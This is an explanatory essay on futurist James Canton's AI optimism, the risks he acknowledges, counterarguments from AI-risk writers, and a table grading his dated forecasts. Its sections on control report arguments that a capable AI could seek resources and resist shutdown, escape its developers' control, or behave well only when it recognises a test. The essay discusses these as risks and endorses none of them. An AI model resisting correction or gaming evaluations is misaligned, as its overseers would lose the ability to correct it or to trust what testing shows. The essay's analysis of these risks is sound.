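# James Canton on artificial intelligence: his optimism, the risks he admits and his forecasting record

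## Who James Canton is and why he expects AI to bring prosperity

James Canton is an American futurist and business adviser who heads the Institute for Global Futures, a think tank and consultancy in San Francisco. Since the late 1990s he has told companies, government agencies and general audiences that artificial intelligence, together with advances in biology and materials, can make the world richer and more peaceful if people learn to direct it. He has written three books for business readers: *Technofutures* (1999), *The Extreme Future* (2006) and *Future Smart* (2015).

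A futurist studies possible futures for a living, usually as an author, speaker and consultant. In *The Future Isn't What It Used To Be*, an IndustryWeek review of Canton's second book, Dave Blanchard wrote that a futurist "gets paid to think about stuff that hasn't happened yet". Most of what is in print about Canton comes from Canton himself or from people selling his books and talks, so the source of each claim matters.

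### Career and books

Canton studied in the 1970s under Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, according to both the reference entry *Canton, James* and Publishers Weekly's review of his second book, *The Extreme Future* (2006). The reference entry also dates his institute to 1990. Much of the other information about his career comes from publicity material. His Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad, says he earned a doctorate in management and social science from the Union Institute & University in 1982, while working at Apple. According to *James Canton*, a profile from the speakers' bureau APB, he was at Apple from 1981 to 1984 and worked on the Macintosh. He then co-founded UmeCorp, according to the same profile, an early AI company whose clients included NASA and Ford, and went on to advise three White House administrations and many military and intelligence bodies.

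Some of these credentials sound grander in some sources than in others. APB lists Canton as a founding member of the advisory board of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school focused on fast-moving technologies, and as co-chair of its forecasting track. The author note to Hachette Book Group's *Future Smart* calls him a "founding board member". According to the press release for the same book, PR Newswire's *James Canton, Ph.D. Releases FUTURE SMART* (2015), The Economist recognised him as one of the leading global futurists. The Economist line that Canton reproduces on his own site, in the Institute for Global Futures' *Future Smart Book*, is much less flattering. It cites him as an example of the futurists "still" to be found "prophesying at the planetary level". The magazine may have praised him more warmly elsewhere.

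Sources also disagree on dates. *Building tomorrow's company* (2017), in Deloitte's Brazilian magazine Mundo Corporativo, gave Canton's age as 56. That is probably wrong, since it would make him about 21 when he finished his doctorate and a teenager in 1978, when APB says he began working on US government policy.

Hay House first published *Technofutures* in 1999. Blackwell's lists the hardback with a date of 1 November 1999, and the reference entry and Canton's own mid-2000s book chapter, *NBIC Convergent Technologies and the Innovation Economy*, give the same publisher and year. Canton also called it "my new book" that December in *Brave Cool World*, an interview by Smith (1999) for the magazine Report on Business. APB's date of 1998 is wrong, and Mundo Corporativo's date of 2004 belongs to a later edition from another press. The date matters because Canton likes to count his forecasts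 from the day he makes them.

### Forecasts, scenarios and convergence

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or probably will, by some date. The *Future Smart* press release contains many, including one that smart machines would design, manage and service 40% of all global businesses by 2025. A scenario is a description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. Canton told Smith that *Technofutures* contained about 50 scenarios. He tends to write them as short fictional scenes in the second person. In his contribution to Computerworld's *Future shock*, the reader is a chief executive in an age when 2.5 billion people are online, and orders the company's computer portal to find every unhappy customer "and make them happy".

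Canton does not always separate scenarios from predictions. In the 1999 interview he introduced the "megaverse", an internet with its own beliefs and behaviour, as one of the book's scenarios. Two sentences later he said that it would emerge, and that human beings would converge with this networked intelligence in under ten years. Anyone assessing his forecasts has to decide whether he meant this as a scenario or a prediction.

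Canton used scenarios most clearly in a 2009 interview with the website SingularityHub, where he described three futures for the world. One is a utopia in which AI allocates resources. Another is a world of richer "haves" living in megacities. He called the third an "implosion". Everyone prospers in one of the three, the utopia, where AI plays the role he gives it in the rest of his argument.

That argument rests on convergence, his idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and neuroscience speed one another up. The NBIC (nano, bio, info, cogno) chapter lists their raw materials as "bits, genes, atoms, and neurons". Computing, the most mature of the four, enables the others by simulating, analysing and storing what they discover. Nanotechnology would let engineers design matter atom by atom, changing what anyone can manufacture. Biology contributes the genome. Canton concedes that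 "we know the least" about neuroscience.

Others shared the idea. Feder, in *Scientists of Very Small Draw Disciplines Together*, a New York Times report that Canton keeps on his site, traced it to the National Science Foundation and a loose group of researchers in government, universities and industry. Canton's list of converging technologies has also changed. In 1999 his four "power tools" were computers, networks, bioscience and nanotechnology. On the Institute for Global Futures' page for *The Extreme Future*, neurotechnology replaces networks. By 2009 he had added quantum science and robotics to make six, as he told the US Air Force reporter Paone (2009) in *Technology convergence could prevent war, futurist says*. A list that changes this much is hard to refute, because another field can replace one that stalls.

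### The argument for prosperity

Canton makes his case in pieces, across books, talks and interviews. Put together, it has four premises and a condition.

The first premise is that converging technologies accelerate because each field makes tools for the others. In 1999 he said that nanotechnology "obviously could not exist without computers, bandwidth and bioscience". As evidence of acceleration, he told Smith that computer power was doubling every nine months and corporate bandwidth every six, and that the previous 50 years had produced over a thousand times more innovations than the 10,000 years before them. In February 2015 he made a larger claim on Coast to Coast AM, an American radio show, forecasting that the next ten years of advances would be like the past 100,000.

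Engineers can measure the doubling times, but the thousandfold figure cannot be measured unless someone defines what counts as one innovation, and Canton did not. Acceleration by itself also does not make people richer or improve their lives. In his own chapter, Canton complains that many medical innovations raise costs. The price of a cortisone shot for a bee sting at his local emergency room had gone from $50 to $300 in a few years. He sensibly concludes that the new technologies will matter only if they are cost-effective, which limits the premise that acceleration brings prosperity.

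Canton also claims that AI can run complicated systems better than people can. Smith objected that after 20 years of waiting for artificial intelligence, the world had only a very good chess machine. Canton answered that people were looking in the wrong place. AI was already in the telephone network and in ordinary products such as camcorders, which used fuzzy logic (rules that allow degrees of truth, not just true and false) to keep their subjects in focus. He said such systems "don't have to be as smart as us", but they do have to be believable and have a purpose.

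This is the best point in the interview because it separates the usefulness of AI from the question of when a machine will match a human mind, and a business can act on it immediately. He weakened it by stretching the term "AI" to cover examples such as a sensor that notices an open refrigerator door, a definition broad enough to include a light switch. He also told Smith in the same conversation that computers would surpass human intelligence in less than 15 to 20 years and that a "synthetic human" was a long way off. These claims are consistent if he meant a machine with a human body or personality, but he did not say so.

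Canton explained to the Air Force in more detail how AI would help. He argued that no human operator can watch an endless number of data streams and find the meaning in them. An AI system can sort the streams, keep track of the situation and offer "decision options" faster than the operator could think of them, while leaving the choice to the operator. His comments on the radio in 2015 apply roughly the same idea beyond military command. The show paraphrased him as saying that AI could better manage energy production, food distribution and geopolitical conflict, and eventually interstellar travel. He also expected it to drive telecoms and financial services.

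The argument works well for energy because a grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and everyone agrees on what a good result looks like. Food is harder because waste and delay, which better routing can reduce, aren't the only causes of hunger. People also go hungry because they have no money or because an army controls the road, and no distribution system can fix that unless somebody with power wants it fixed. Someone would still have to set the AI's goals even in the utopia of 2009, where it allocates the resources.

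Canton had a separate argument about conflict. He told Paone that converging technologies would form a "super-intelligence" so formidable that rational states would see no point in fighting. He called this a new form of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will strike first if both would die. He also expected the linked world market to favour peace, and states to cooperate against terrorists and other non-state attackers. But he said that the United States would build these systems faster and better than anyone else, and that an arms race had already begun. Those two claims fit badly with mutual deterrence, which works because neither side can win. If one country is pulling ahead, its rivals have a reason to act before the gap widens, and the leader may come to think that it could win.

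From management the case moves to work. New technologies create new industries, and the industries create jobs. The press release for *Future Smart* gives the strongest version: 70% of the jobs available in 2025 did not yet exist in 2015. According to IndustryWeek, the leading occupations of 2030 in *The Extreme Future* include climate-change forecasters and, rather charmingly, poets. What the premise needs is a net figure, and a share of new kinds of job is not one. An economy could fill 70% of its posts with occupations nobody had heard of and still employ fewer people. The same release has smart machines running energy, commerce, finance and manufacturing "without humans", and nothing in it reconciles the two. By 2017 Canton was more careful. He asked aloud whether AI would replace jobs or improve them, and answered that "we will learn what fits where". (On Coast to Coast AM in 2015 he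 had already warned that old jobs would vanish.)

Canton's last premise, and the one his clients pay for, is that whoever adapts early gains most. He told Mundo Corporativo that every company should run a "future lab", look for ideas outside its own industry and keep a plan for the next three or ten years, and that firms that didn't would be left behind. According to getAbstract's summary of *Future Smart*, he advises individuals to learn to code and build adaptable skills, and warns that looking at the past gives a false view of what is coming. That warning is odd from a futurist, since Blanchard describes the trade as analysing large amounts of historical information.

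If the premise is true, it shows that early adapters will do better than late ones, which is equally compatible with everyone prospering and with the megacities of the "haves". Canton acknowledges in the NBIC chapter that the new technologies will be no "magic bullet" for closing the gap between rich and poor. His remedy is to widen access. Asked in 2017 what he would tell Donald Trump, he said that the president should concentrate on providing technology and education to every citizen.

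On Coast to Coast AM, Canton predicted a decade of "prosperity and peace" only if people learned to control the development of AI and robotics and made it serve humanity, but the four premises don't show that they will.

### How far "optimist" fits

Reviewers of Canton's *The Extreme Future* disagreed about his temperament. Booklist's reviewer called him optimistic about the future, in a review quoted on the Institute for Global Futures' page for the book. Blanchard recommended it as an antidote to *The World Is Flat*, Thomas Friedman's largely cheerful account of globalisation, because he found Canton's tone "much more alarmist". He thought it crossed into fear-mongering in places, as when Canton wrote that democracy was at risk because "we are running out of energy". The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought Canton used alarm mainly to get Americans to safeguard the century before somebody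 else shaped it, and that forecasting was a secondary aim.

Blanchard also reprinted the book's list of ten threats that could "kill America's future", which runs from religious fundamentalism and a damaged environment to poor schools and attacks on privacy. Two of the ten, a workforce without high-tech skills and reduced funding for research, are about having too little technology. None is about machines that people cannot control. In 2006 Canton feared many things, and he mostly proposed technology as the remedy. That makes him a techno-optimist, someone who thinks that new technology will on the whole make human life much better, though a techno-optimist can still be pessimistic about nearly everything else.

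Canton's pessimism is most persistent on climate change. In the 2009 SingularityHub interview, he doubted that people could fully manage the damage. The 2015 press release calls climate change "our next World War" and predicts mass migration and failing governments, but its next sentence predicts a climate engineering market worth trillions by 2030. Similarly, in *Future Smart*, a chapter called "The Uncomfortable Truth" comes directly before one called "Hack the Planet". His earlier argument about energy also moves from a threat to a technological remedy. In the mid-2000s, he estimated that the world used about 12 terawatts and would need 30 by 2050, and that without at least 10 more by 2025 the risk of wars over energy would rise. He looked to new materials for a breakthrough, but said only that they "could possibly" deliver it.

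When Mundo Corporativo interviewed Canton for its July to September 2017 issue, he still saw more reasons for optimism than for pessimism, according to the interviewer. This is his latest dated statement on AI that is easy to find, and none has turned up from 2025 or 2026. APB still advertises a talk by him on AI. Its profile of him mentions COVID and the conflict in Ukraine, so it probably dates from 2022 or later, but a speakers' bureau's promotional text is weak evidence of his current views. Canton made the case for prosperity in his own words before the public had used chatbots like ChatGPT.

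## The risks Canton admits, and where AI-risk writers disagree with him

Canton's forecast of prosperity depends on people learning to direct AI, so he has to admit that they might fail. He warns of dangers to jobs, security and human control. He has continued to discuss AI since his 2017 interview, mostly in talks and podcasts.

### Jobs

Canton is bluntest about jobs. On Coast to Coast AM in 2015, he warned that old jobs would vanish. His remedy was to "learn at a faster pace, integrate at a faster pace", because the new technologies were "creating almost two civilizations side by side", though he did not say who would belong to each.

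Schooling is part of the same remedy. The host of Spreaker's *The 5 Most Impactful Technologies of 21st Century* (2018), a podcast interview with Canton, listed the future of work and fixing a broken education system among their topics. The Harry Walker Agency, a speakers' bureau, mentions only the gains when it advertises his keynote on AI, saying that thinking machines are "creating new jobs".

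Learning faster helps a displaced worker only if there is work that people can learn before machines can do it. Earlier waves of automation usually left such work, because a power loom could not learn bookkeeping, but a general AI system might learn the new jobs too. Canton's belief in acceleration makes this problem harder for him to answer, because the faster the technology moves, the sooner any new skill goes out of date.

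The evidence on employment is mixed. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They suggest that AI replaces book learning more easily than the know-how people pick up on the job. If they are right, Canton's remedy looks weaker, because schools mostly teach book learning.

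AI's effect on jobs is hard to see across the whole economy. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found in February 2026 no effect on total employment so far, though it found some signs of weaker demand for beginners in exposed jobs such as writing. Old jobs had not vanished on the scale Canton described, and these findings don't show new ones replacing them. The findings rest on data from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable systems of late 2026.

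### Security

On security, Canton worries mainly about what other people will do with the technology. Besides the arms race and the non-state attackers he described to Paone in 2009, he expected "a real sea change" when military robots went from partial to full autonomy. Fully autonomous robots would be able to sense, analyse, authenticate and engage a target.

His remedy is again to move faster than the opponent. He advised the Air Force to look for ideas in what he called "edge cultures", such as video games, healthcare and finance. On a podcast from the Modern War Institute at West Point, probably in 2017, he discussed how armed forces could use innovations from hackers and amateur "makers" with few ties to government. But an army's enemies can pick up the same techniques from hobbyists, and adopting them quickly does not prevent that.

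Canton has less of an answer to the misuse of AI by its lawful owners. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013), emphasized this danger. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he cited the US National Security Agency, which had collected data on millions of phone calls. Barrat argued that the agency had built tools "too powerful for them to use responsibly". Adopting AI faster would have made that problem worse.

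### Control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A chatbot that flatters its users is badly aligned, but its owner can switch it off. Writers who fear catastrophe are worried about a badly aligned system that can also prevent anyone from switching it off.

In 2015 Canton said prosperity depended on people learning to control AI, though only the radio show's paraphrase of this survives. The next year he gave a whole talk on control, "Machines That Think: The Good, Bad and Scary of A.I.", at TEDxMarin, an independently organised event in California. TEDxMarin lists him in the same programme as the physician Larry Brilliant, whose talk, *Career with Compassion*, is dated September 2016.

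On the page for the TEDxMarin talk *Machines That Think*, the organisers asked what happens "if we do nothing to control machines that can think". According to the video's description, which the website Kidibot reposted, Canton expects AI to spread through everyday life and help with global problems. He also encourages the audience to think about its direction and "how to maintain control of what we create". These are other people's summaries, but they agree with the radio paraphrase that people could lose control through neglect and that the remedy is to pay attention in time.

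He had been more confident in 2009, when he told Paone that independent robots were no cause for alarm, though the "Terminator" films had frightened people. Robots did not need to be as intelligent as human beings, he said, and "we don't want them to be". In Paone's paraphrase, humans would always be in a position to check the machines' power. The argument is reasonable as long as the machines stay less intelligent than the people checking them. But the Harry Walker Agency now sells his AI keynote with the warning that AI may become smarter than humans sooner than we think. If that is right, the main reason for his 2009 reassurance no longer holds, and he has not replaced it with anything as definite in his later remarks on control.

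### The Army podcasts

Canton's most recent long discussions of AI were for the US Army. In June 2023 he and James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, appeared on an episode of the podcast The Convergence, *One brain chip, please! Neuro-AI with two of the Maddest Scientists!* (2023). The podcast is part of Mad Scientist, an Army initiative that gathers outside ideas about future warfare. They talked for an hour about the merging of neuroscience and AI, its effect on war, and where the United States was falling behind its competitors and adversaries.

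The Army's editors summarised the conversation in bullet points, some of which the blog Climateer Investing reprinted. One describes an "asymmetry in ethics", in which one society may permit and pursue what another prohibits. Others call for "moonshot" projects that bring brain scientists and AI researchers together, and for using other species, or drones modelled on animals, in place of people. Another credits a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with creating neural nets, but researchers were building them decades earlier, in the 1950s. The editors did not say which man made which point, so attributing any of them to Canton or Giordano would be guesswork.

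The pair returned in May 2024 for The Convergence's *Threat #49*, about a new threat that combines the two fields. The Army's editors wrote in their introduction that the "quest for dominance and advantage" would favour countries that drop industrial-age processes and coordinate public and private science. Canton held a similar view of the arms race in 2009.

### The case that control could fail

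The AI-risk writers share more of Canton's hopes than their reputation suggests. In *Artificial intelligence*, Thornhill (2016) profiled the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for the Financial Times two months before Canton's TEDxMarin talk. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), said it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever developed a superintelligent machine. He thought that AI might compress into the near future all the inventions humans would otherwise make over 40,000 years. Canton's figure for the coming decade was similarly large, at 100,000 years.

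They do differ on what could go wrong. Barrat starts with a machine that is better than people at AI research and can therefore improve itself. It keeps its original goal, which might be as harmless as playing chess or picking stocks. More money and energy make almost any goal easier to reach, so the machine seeks them. It also tries to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it cannot reach its goal if it is unplugged. Barrat calls these tendencies drives. A machine needs only a goal and enough ability to plan for it to have these drives, even without malice or consciousness.

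Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the risk comes from how engineers usually instruct machines, which is to give them a fixed objective and let them find the best way to achieve it. People can't write down everything they care about, so a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want.

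Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most pessimistic of the group. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no one can read from those numbers what goals it will pursue in new circumstances. They expect a superintelligent system built this way to pursue goals that nobody intended, and to be capable enough to achieve them in ways that harm humanity. They call for an international halt to advanced AI development.

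Some of these fears predate the current debate and concern the technologies Canton likes best. The introduction to *The Myth Of AI*, an online discussion on Edge, quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened "to make humans an endangered species". At the time, Canton was promoting nearly the same technologies as power tools for business.

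### A management task or an unsolved problem

Canton addresses managers and officials, and much of what he calls control is their responsibility. They can decide who uses a system, what data it receives and whether a person must approve its decisions. The AI-risk writers don't dispute this. Barrat wanted a partnership between governments and AI companies, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which developers would share ideas about security.

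But Barrat also said that people "must develop a science for understanding" superintelligent machines before living alongside them, and here he and Canton differ. A government can require a bridge to carry a certain load because engineers know how to calculate loads, but nobody has a comparable method for showing that an AI system will still accept correction once it is more capable than the people testing it. Bostrom made a similar point in 2016, when he told Thornhill that general regulation would be premature and that the urgent work was learning to predict and control advanced artificial agents.

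Canton has not answered this argument directly. His best reply would probably build on his 1999 remark that useful AI does not have to be as smart as people. A company can buy limited systems, put a person in charge of each and refuse anything it cannot switch off. Such systems would be enough for most of the savings he expects in energy or logistics. This is good advice for customers, but it does not restrict developers, who are building general systems and can run their most capable ones internally before selling them.

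In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of a claim by Anthropic, a leading AI company, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

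Canton could fairly point to the low risk, and to an outside body checking a company's claims, which is the kind of oversight a manager would recommend. But METR's main reason for reassurance is that AI capabilities are limited, and this should worry Canton more than it would worry a sceptic who expects progress to stall. If capabilities grow as he expects, that reassurance will disappear while the technical problem remains.

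### Whether there is a second try

When Canton tells people to learn faster, he assumes they will still be able to use what they learn. Societies have handled most technologies by learning from mistakes. Cars, for example, killed people for decades while engineers and legislators worked out seat belts. Bostrom, however, thinks humanity has only one chance to get the transition to superintelligence right. A system that can resist correction would also prevent people from fixing the mistake.

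Yudkowsky and Soares make this the centre of their argument. Engineers can experiment only on systems too weak to escape them, and must then apply what they have learned to one that is strong enough to escape. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. Russell adds a reason to doubt that there will be much warning. Thornhill recounts that Russell likes to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of energy from the atom as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to get it.

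Canton could most plausibly reply that AI arrives gradually. He has argued since 1999 that it slips into ordinary products, and a long series of weaker systems would give people many small failures to study. Bostrom conceded to Thornhill that research might stall, as it had in earlier "AI winters", which would leave more time. Biologists also set a somewhat encouraging precedent in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree safety rules for genetic engineering before any disaster had happened. Bostrom and Barrat both hold the meeting up as a model.

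Small failures are useful only if powerful systems fail in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports Canton about current systems, which it judges to lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. It also reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use. This weakens the gradualist reply, because a model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test.

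The one-try argument doesn't settle how much to give up for safety, though. Bostrom told Thornhill that his recommendations made sense whether the risk was 1% or 80%, and were "not sensitive to one's level of optimism". He mostly recommended research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. A worldwide halt would mean giving up far more, since it would also delay the medicines and wealth that Canton and Bostrom both expect. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt therefore depends on the risk being high. Canton could accept all of Bostrom's research programme and remain just as optimistic.

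### Whether to race

Canton sees competition between states mainly as a reason to build quickly. In his 2009 account, American superiority keeps the peace by deterring adversaries. Barrat describes the same race as dangerous. He counted 56 nations developing battlefield robots and expected the best AI to go into weapons. He also expected profit and secrecy to discourage the sharing that safety requires, because Google would not open its research to competitors, nor the Pentagon its laboratories to China. Bostrom feared that less scrupulous researchers, rushing to be first, would skip sensible precautions.

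The comparison with nuclear deterrence weakens Canton's argument, because mutually assured destruction depends on each government controlling its own weapons. If a government loses control of its own AI, a rival's arsenal would not deter the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first, and they want a treaty under which governments would monitor the most powerful computer chips.

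Canton could answer that if one side holds back, a less scrupulous rival will take the lead. The Army's phrase about asymmetric ethics expresses this idea, whoever said it. He could add that a country needs a comfortable lead to be careful, and that a month is too short. This is a serious argument, and a treaty without reliable inspection would not answer it. But it holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. In the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, Bengio and his co-authors warned that competitive pressure may lead companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority.

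Canton's idea of cooperation may help his case more than his idea of deterrence. He expected even states that are not allies to join forces against non-state attackers. He could extend this argument to an AI system that nobody could stop, because it would threaten every government in much the same way. The rivals would then have to let one another inspect the systems he expects them to race to build.

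## How his dated forecasts have turned out

Canton tells people to hurry because he thinks technology is moving faster than they realise. He has made dated forecasts since at least 1997, and enough of those dates have passed to test that belief.

The table below gives each forecast in its published wording or close to it, with its date, its source and one of five marks. A forecast is right if the event happened in time, wrong if it did not, and partly right if only part of it happened. It is not yet due if its date is still in the future, and too vague if it has no date or no outcome clear enough for two people to agree on whether it came true. The table lists direction separately because a forecaster can predict the direction of a change correctly but misjudge its speed.

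These marks don't support an overall percentage. The forecasts come from interviews, reviews and publicity, and reporters and publicists prefer the boldest lines, so a score would partly reflect their choices. Much of the wording is also second-hand. Several claims from *The Extreme Future* come from reviews by the World Future Society and the Philadelphia Inquirer, which Canton's institute reprints, and a reviewer can easily leave out a qualifier such as "could". For *Technofutures*, the evidence is Canton's answers to interviewers who asked about the book.

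Information on the outcomes comes mostly from public bodies such as the United Nations and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The count of millionaires comes from the *Global Wealth Report 2025* by the Swiss bank UBS.

| Forecast | Source | What happened | Mark | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will surpass human intelligence in under 15 to 20 years | Smith, 1999 | By 2019 they had done so only at narrow tasks such as chess and Go | Wrong | Right |
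| Over a billion millionaires by 2025 | World Future Society, on the 2006 book | About 60 million at the end of 2024 (UBS) | Wrong | Right |
| Top jobs of 2015 include organ cloners | Philadelphia Inquirer, on the 2006 book | The job did not exist in 2015 | Wrong | Unclear |
| Hydrogen-based energy systems by 2040 | Publishers Weekly, 2006 | Hydrogen still goes mainly to refineries and chemical plants | Not yet due | Unclear |
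| Western lifespans beyond 150 years | World Future Society, on the 2006 book | No date given; the verified record is 122 | Too vague | Unclear |
| 8 billion people by 2050 | Canton, 2009 | The UN dated the eight billionth person to November 2022 | Wrong | Right |
| Poverty, war and terrorism down 80% by 2035 | Canton, 2009 | Extreme poverty has roughly halved; war has increased | Not yet due | Mixed |
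| Ten years of advances like the past 100,000 | Coast to Coast AM, 2015 | No agreed measure | Too vague | Unclear |
| A decade of prosperity and peace, if people handle AI correctly | Coast to Coast AM, 2015 | World output grew by about a third; wars multiplied | Too vague | Mixed |
| Mobile internet connects all people and products by 2020 | PR Newswire, 2015 | About 60% of people were online in 2020 | Partly right | Right |
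| Smart machines run 40% of businesses by 2025, without humans | PR Newswire, 2015 | One in five EU firms with ten or more staff used any AI in 2025 (Eurostat) | Wrong | Right |
| Robots and drones will drive, teach and fight | Publisher's blurb, 2015 | All three happen in places; no date given | Too vague | Right |

### Wealth, population and work

The millionaire forecast fails on arithmetic. A billion millionaires would own at least $1,000 trillion. At the end of 2024, the 60 million millionaires UBS counted held about $226 trillion, nearly half of all the personal wealth it measured. If a billion people had split all the wealth UBS measured equally, leaving nothing for anyone else, each would have had less than half a million dollars. The reviewer may have misreported the number, but Canton's institute has left it on display.

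His forecast of "8 billion by 2050" was out of date when he made it. In its 2008 projections, the United Nations already expected the population to reach about 8 billion in the mid-2020s and more than 9 billion by 2050. If he meant 8 billion as a minimum, the forecast was one that demographers already accepted.

The World Future Society also credits *The Extreme Future* with the forecast that two in three people would live in a "water-stressed area" by 2025, a projection that UN agencies had circulated for years. Whether it came true depends on how water stress is defined. The hydrologists Mesfin Mekonnen and Arjen Hoekstra estimated in 2016 that 4 billion people, then about two-thirds of humanity, faced severe scarcity for at least one month a year. Counts of people living in countries under water stress all year are much lower.

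Canton also followed a consensus on jobs, with worse results. In U.S. News & World Report's *Futurist James Canton Looks Ahead*, an interview from before his 2006 book, he said that the American workforce would be short of more than 15 million people by 2015. That year the country had more unemployed people (about 8 million) than vacancies (between 5 and 6 million). Fear of a labour shortage was already common, and Canton had taken a shaky projection for 2010, enlarged it and moved it to 2015. IndustryWeek's *How Big a Shortage* (2003) reported the earlier projection, a shortfall of 10.03 million workers, and attributed it to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It also quoted a warning that such estimates might not be accurate from Carl Van Horn, a Rutgers University professor who directed its workforce research centre. In 2010, after the financial crisis, nearly 15 million Americans were out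 of work.

He has been predicting organ cloning for longer. He told Smith in 1999 that people would have the tools to clone organs, and Zdeb's *Fast Forward to Robo Health* (2002) introduced his ideas by describing a world where it was routine. Forecasts published after 2015 still placed the job in the future. The World Economic Forum's *From robotics vet to holoportation specialist* (2016) listed artificial organ farming among five jobs that could exist by 2030, and Terry's *From Biohacker to Organ Farmer* (2017) included organ farmers among future biotech jobs. The closest existing equivalent is the gene-edited pig kidney, which surgeons first transplanted into a living patient in 2024. The same list also included quantum scientists, whom physics departments had employed since the 1920s.

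In the 2002 article, Canton made a more precise health forecast, that from 2003 Americans would begin carrying a "smart card" with their drugs, allergies and illnesses on a chip. He was right that patients' histories would become digital, but American hospitals put the records on servers and the card never caught on in the United States. Taiwan had given its population something similar by 2004.

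His claim about 150-year lifespans is hard to grade for a different reason. The oldest people now alive were born around 1910, so nobody can reach 150 before about 2060, and Canton could repeat the forecast until then without it being tested.

Killian's *Dr. Canton on NPR*, from about 2009, records a more useful set of forecasts, because several were short-range. Canton said that within one to three years employers would pay a premium for people who understood cap-and-trade, in which companies trade permits to emit carbon. A national cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but died in the Senate the next year, so the forecast was wrong for the country as a whole, though California later started its own scheme. He did better on consumer genomics. With DNA tests at about $200, he expected more and more people to want to know their risks, and by early 2019 more than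 26 million had taken a test. He also thought that people could colonise Mars by 2030. That date has not yet passed, but Earth and Mars line up for the trip only about every 26 months, so settlers would have to leave in the launch window at the end of 2026 or the next one, around the end of 2028.

### Poverty, war and terrorism down 80% by 2035

In one of his 2009 forecasts, Canton said that poverty, war and terrorism would fall by 80% by 2035. The forecast has a number and a date but lacks other information needed to grade it. If each falls by the same fraction *r* every year for 26 years, then (1 − *r*)^26 must equal 0.20, so *r* is about 0.06, or 6% a year. In 2026, after 17 years, the remaining share should be 0.94^17, or about 0.35, so each of the three should have fallen by about 65%.

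Comparable figures for poverty, war and terrorism run to 2024, by which time Canton's forecast implied a fall of about 60%. He gave no baseline, so the table starts from 2009. For poverty it uses the World Bank's share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and for war the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count of armed conflicts that involve a state and kill at least 25 people a year. Deaths from terrorism come from the Global Terrorism Database for 2009 and the Global Terrorism Index for 2024. These two sources define terrorism differently, so the change in deaths is approximate.

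| Measure | 2009 | 2024 | Change | Level needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | about 18% | 8.5% | down by about half | about 7% |
| Armed conflicts involving a state | 36 | 61 | up by about 70% | 14 |
| Deaths from terrorism | about 9,000 | about 7,600 | down by about a sixth | about 3,600 |

Poverty comes closest to the 80% fall Canton forecast. If the fall is assumed to happen in equal yearly amounts instead of at a steady percentage rate, only 46% was needed by 2024, and poverty was on course. But the result again depends on the measure. The number of poor people has fallen less than their share of the population, because the population grew, and the fall is smaller still with a higher poverty line. Most of the improvement came before 2015, much of it from economic growth in China and India. The World Bank expected the share still to be about 7.3% in 2030,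 while Canton's forecast requires 3.6% by 2035.

War has increased since 2009, moving further from Canton's target. The 61 conflicts of 2024 were the most in any year since the Uppsala records began in 1946, and they killed several times as many people as the conflicts of 2009. Reaching his target of about seven conflicts by 2035 would require a fall of nearly 18% every year from 2024, and nothing like that has happened since 1946.

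Terrorism is lower than in 2009 but has declined much more slowly than Canton forecast. Deaths rose steeply with Islamic State in the mid-2010s and then fell, so a forecast of decline made in 2015 would look considerably better than one made in 2009.

The forecast isn't due for another nine years, so it is still ungraded. It will come true only if all three fall, so it is at most as likely as a fall in war, the least likely of the three.

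### Forecasts about AI

Canton's forecasts about AI are usually better on direction than his other forecasts, and they are nearly always too early.

The oldest forecast dates from 1997, when Canton told a convention of investment consultants in Dallas that new technologies would "rock your world". Troy reported in *Envisioning Stock Trading Where the Brokers Are 'Bots'* that Canton expected individuals to have "stock bots" on call within three to five years. The bots would decide, negotiate and trade for them, and the broker's advisory role would become obsolete. Burns, covering what appears to be the same speech in *Money Management May Become Man Vs. Machine, Futurist Says*, reported that Canton expected "digital agents" to compare mutual funds for investors and haggle over the fees.

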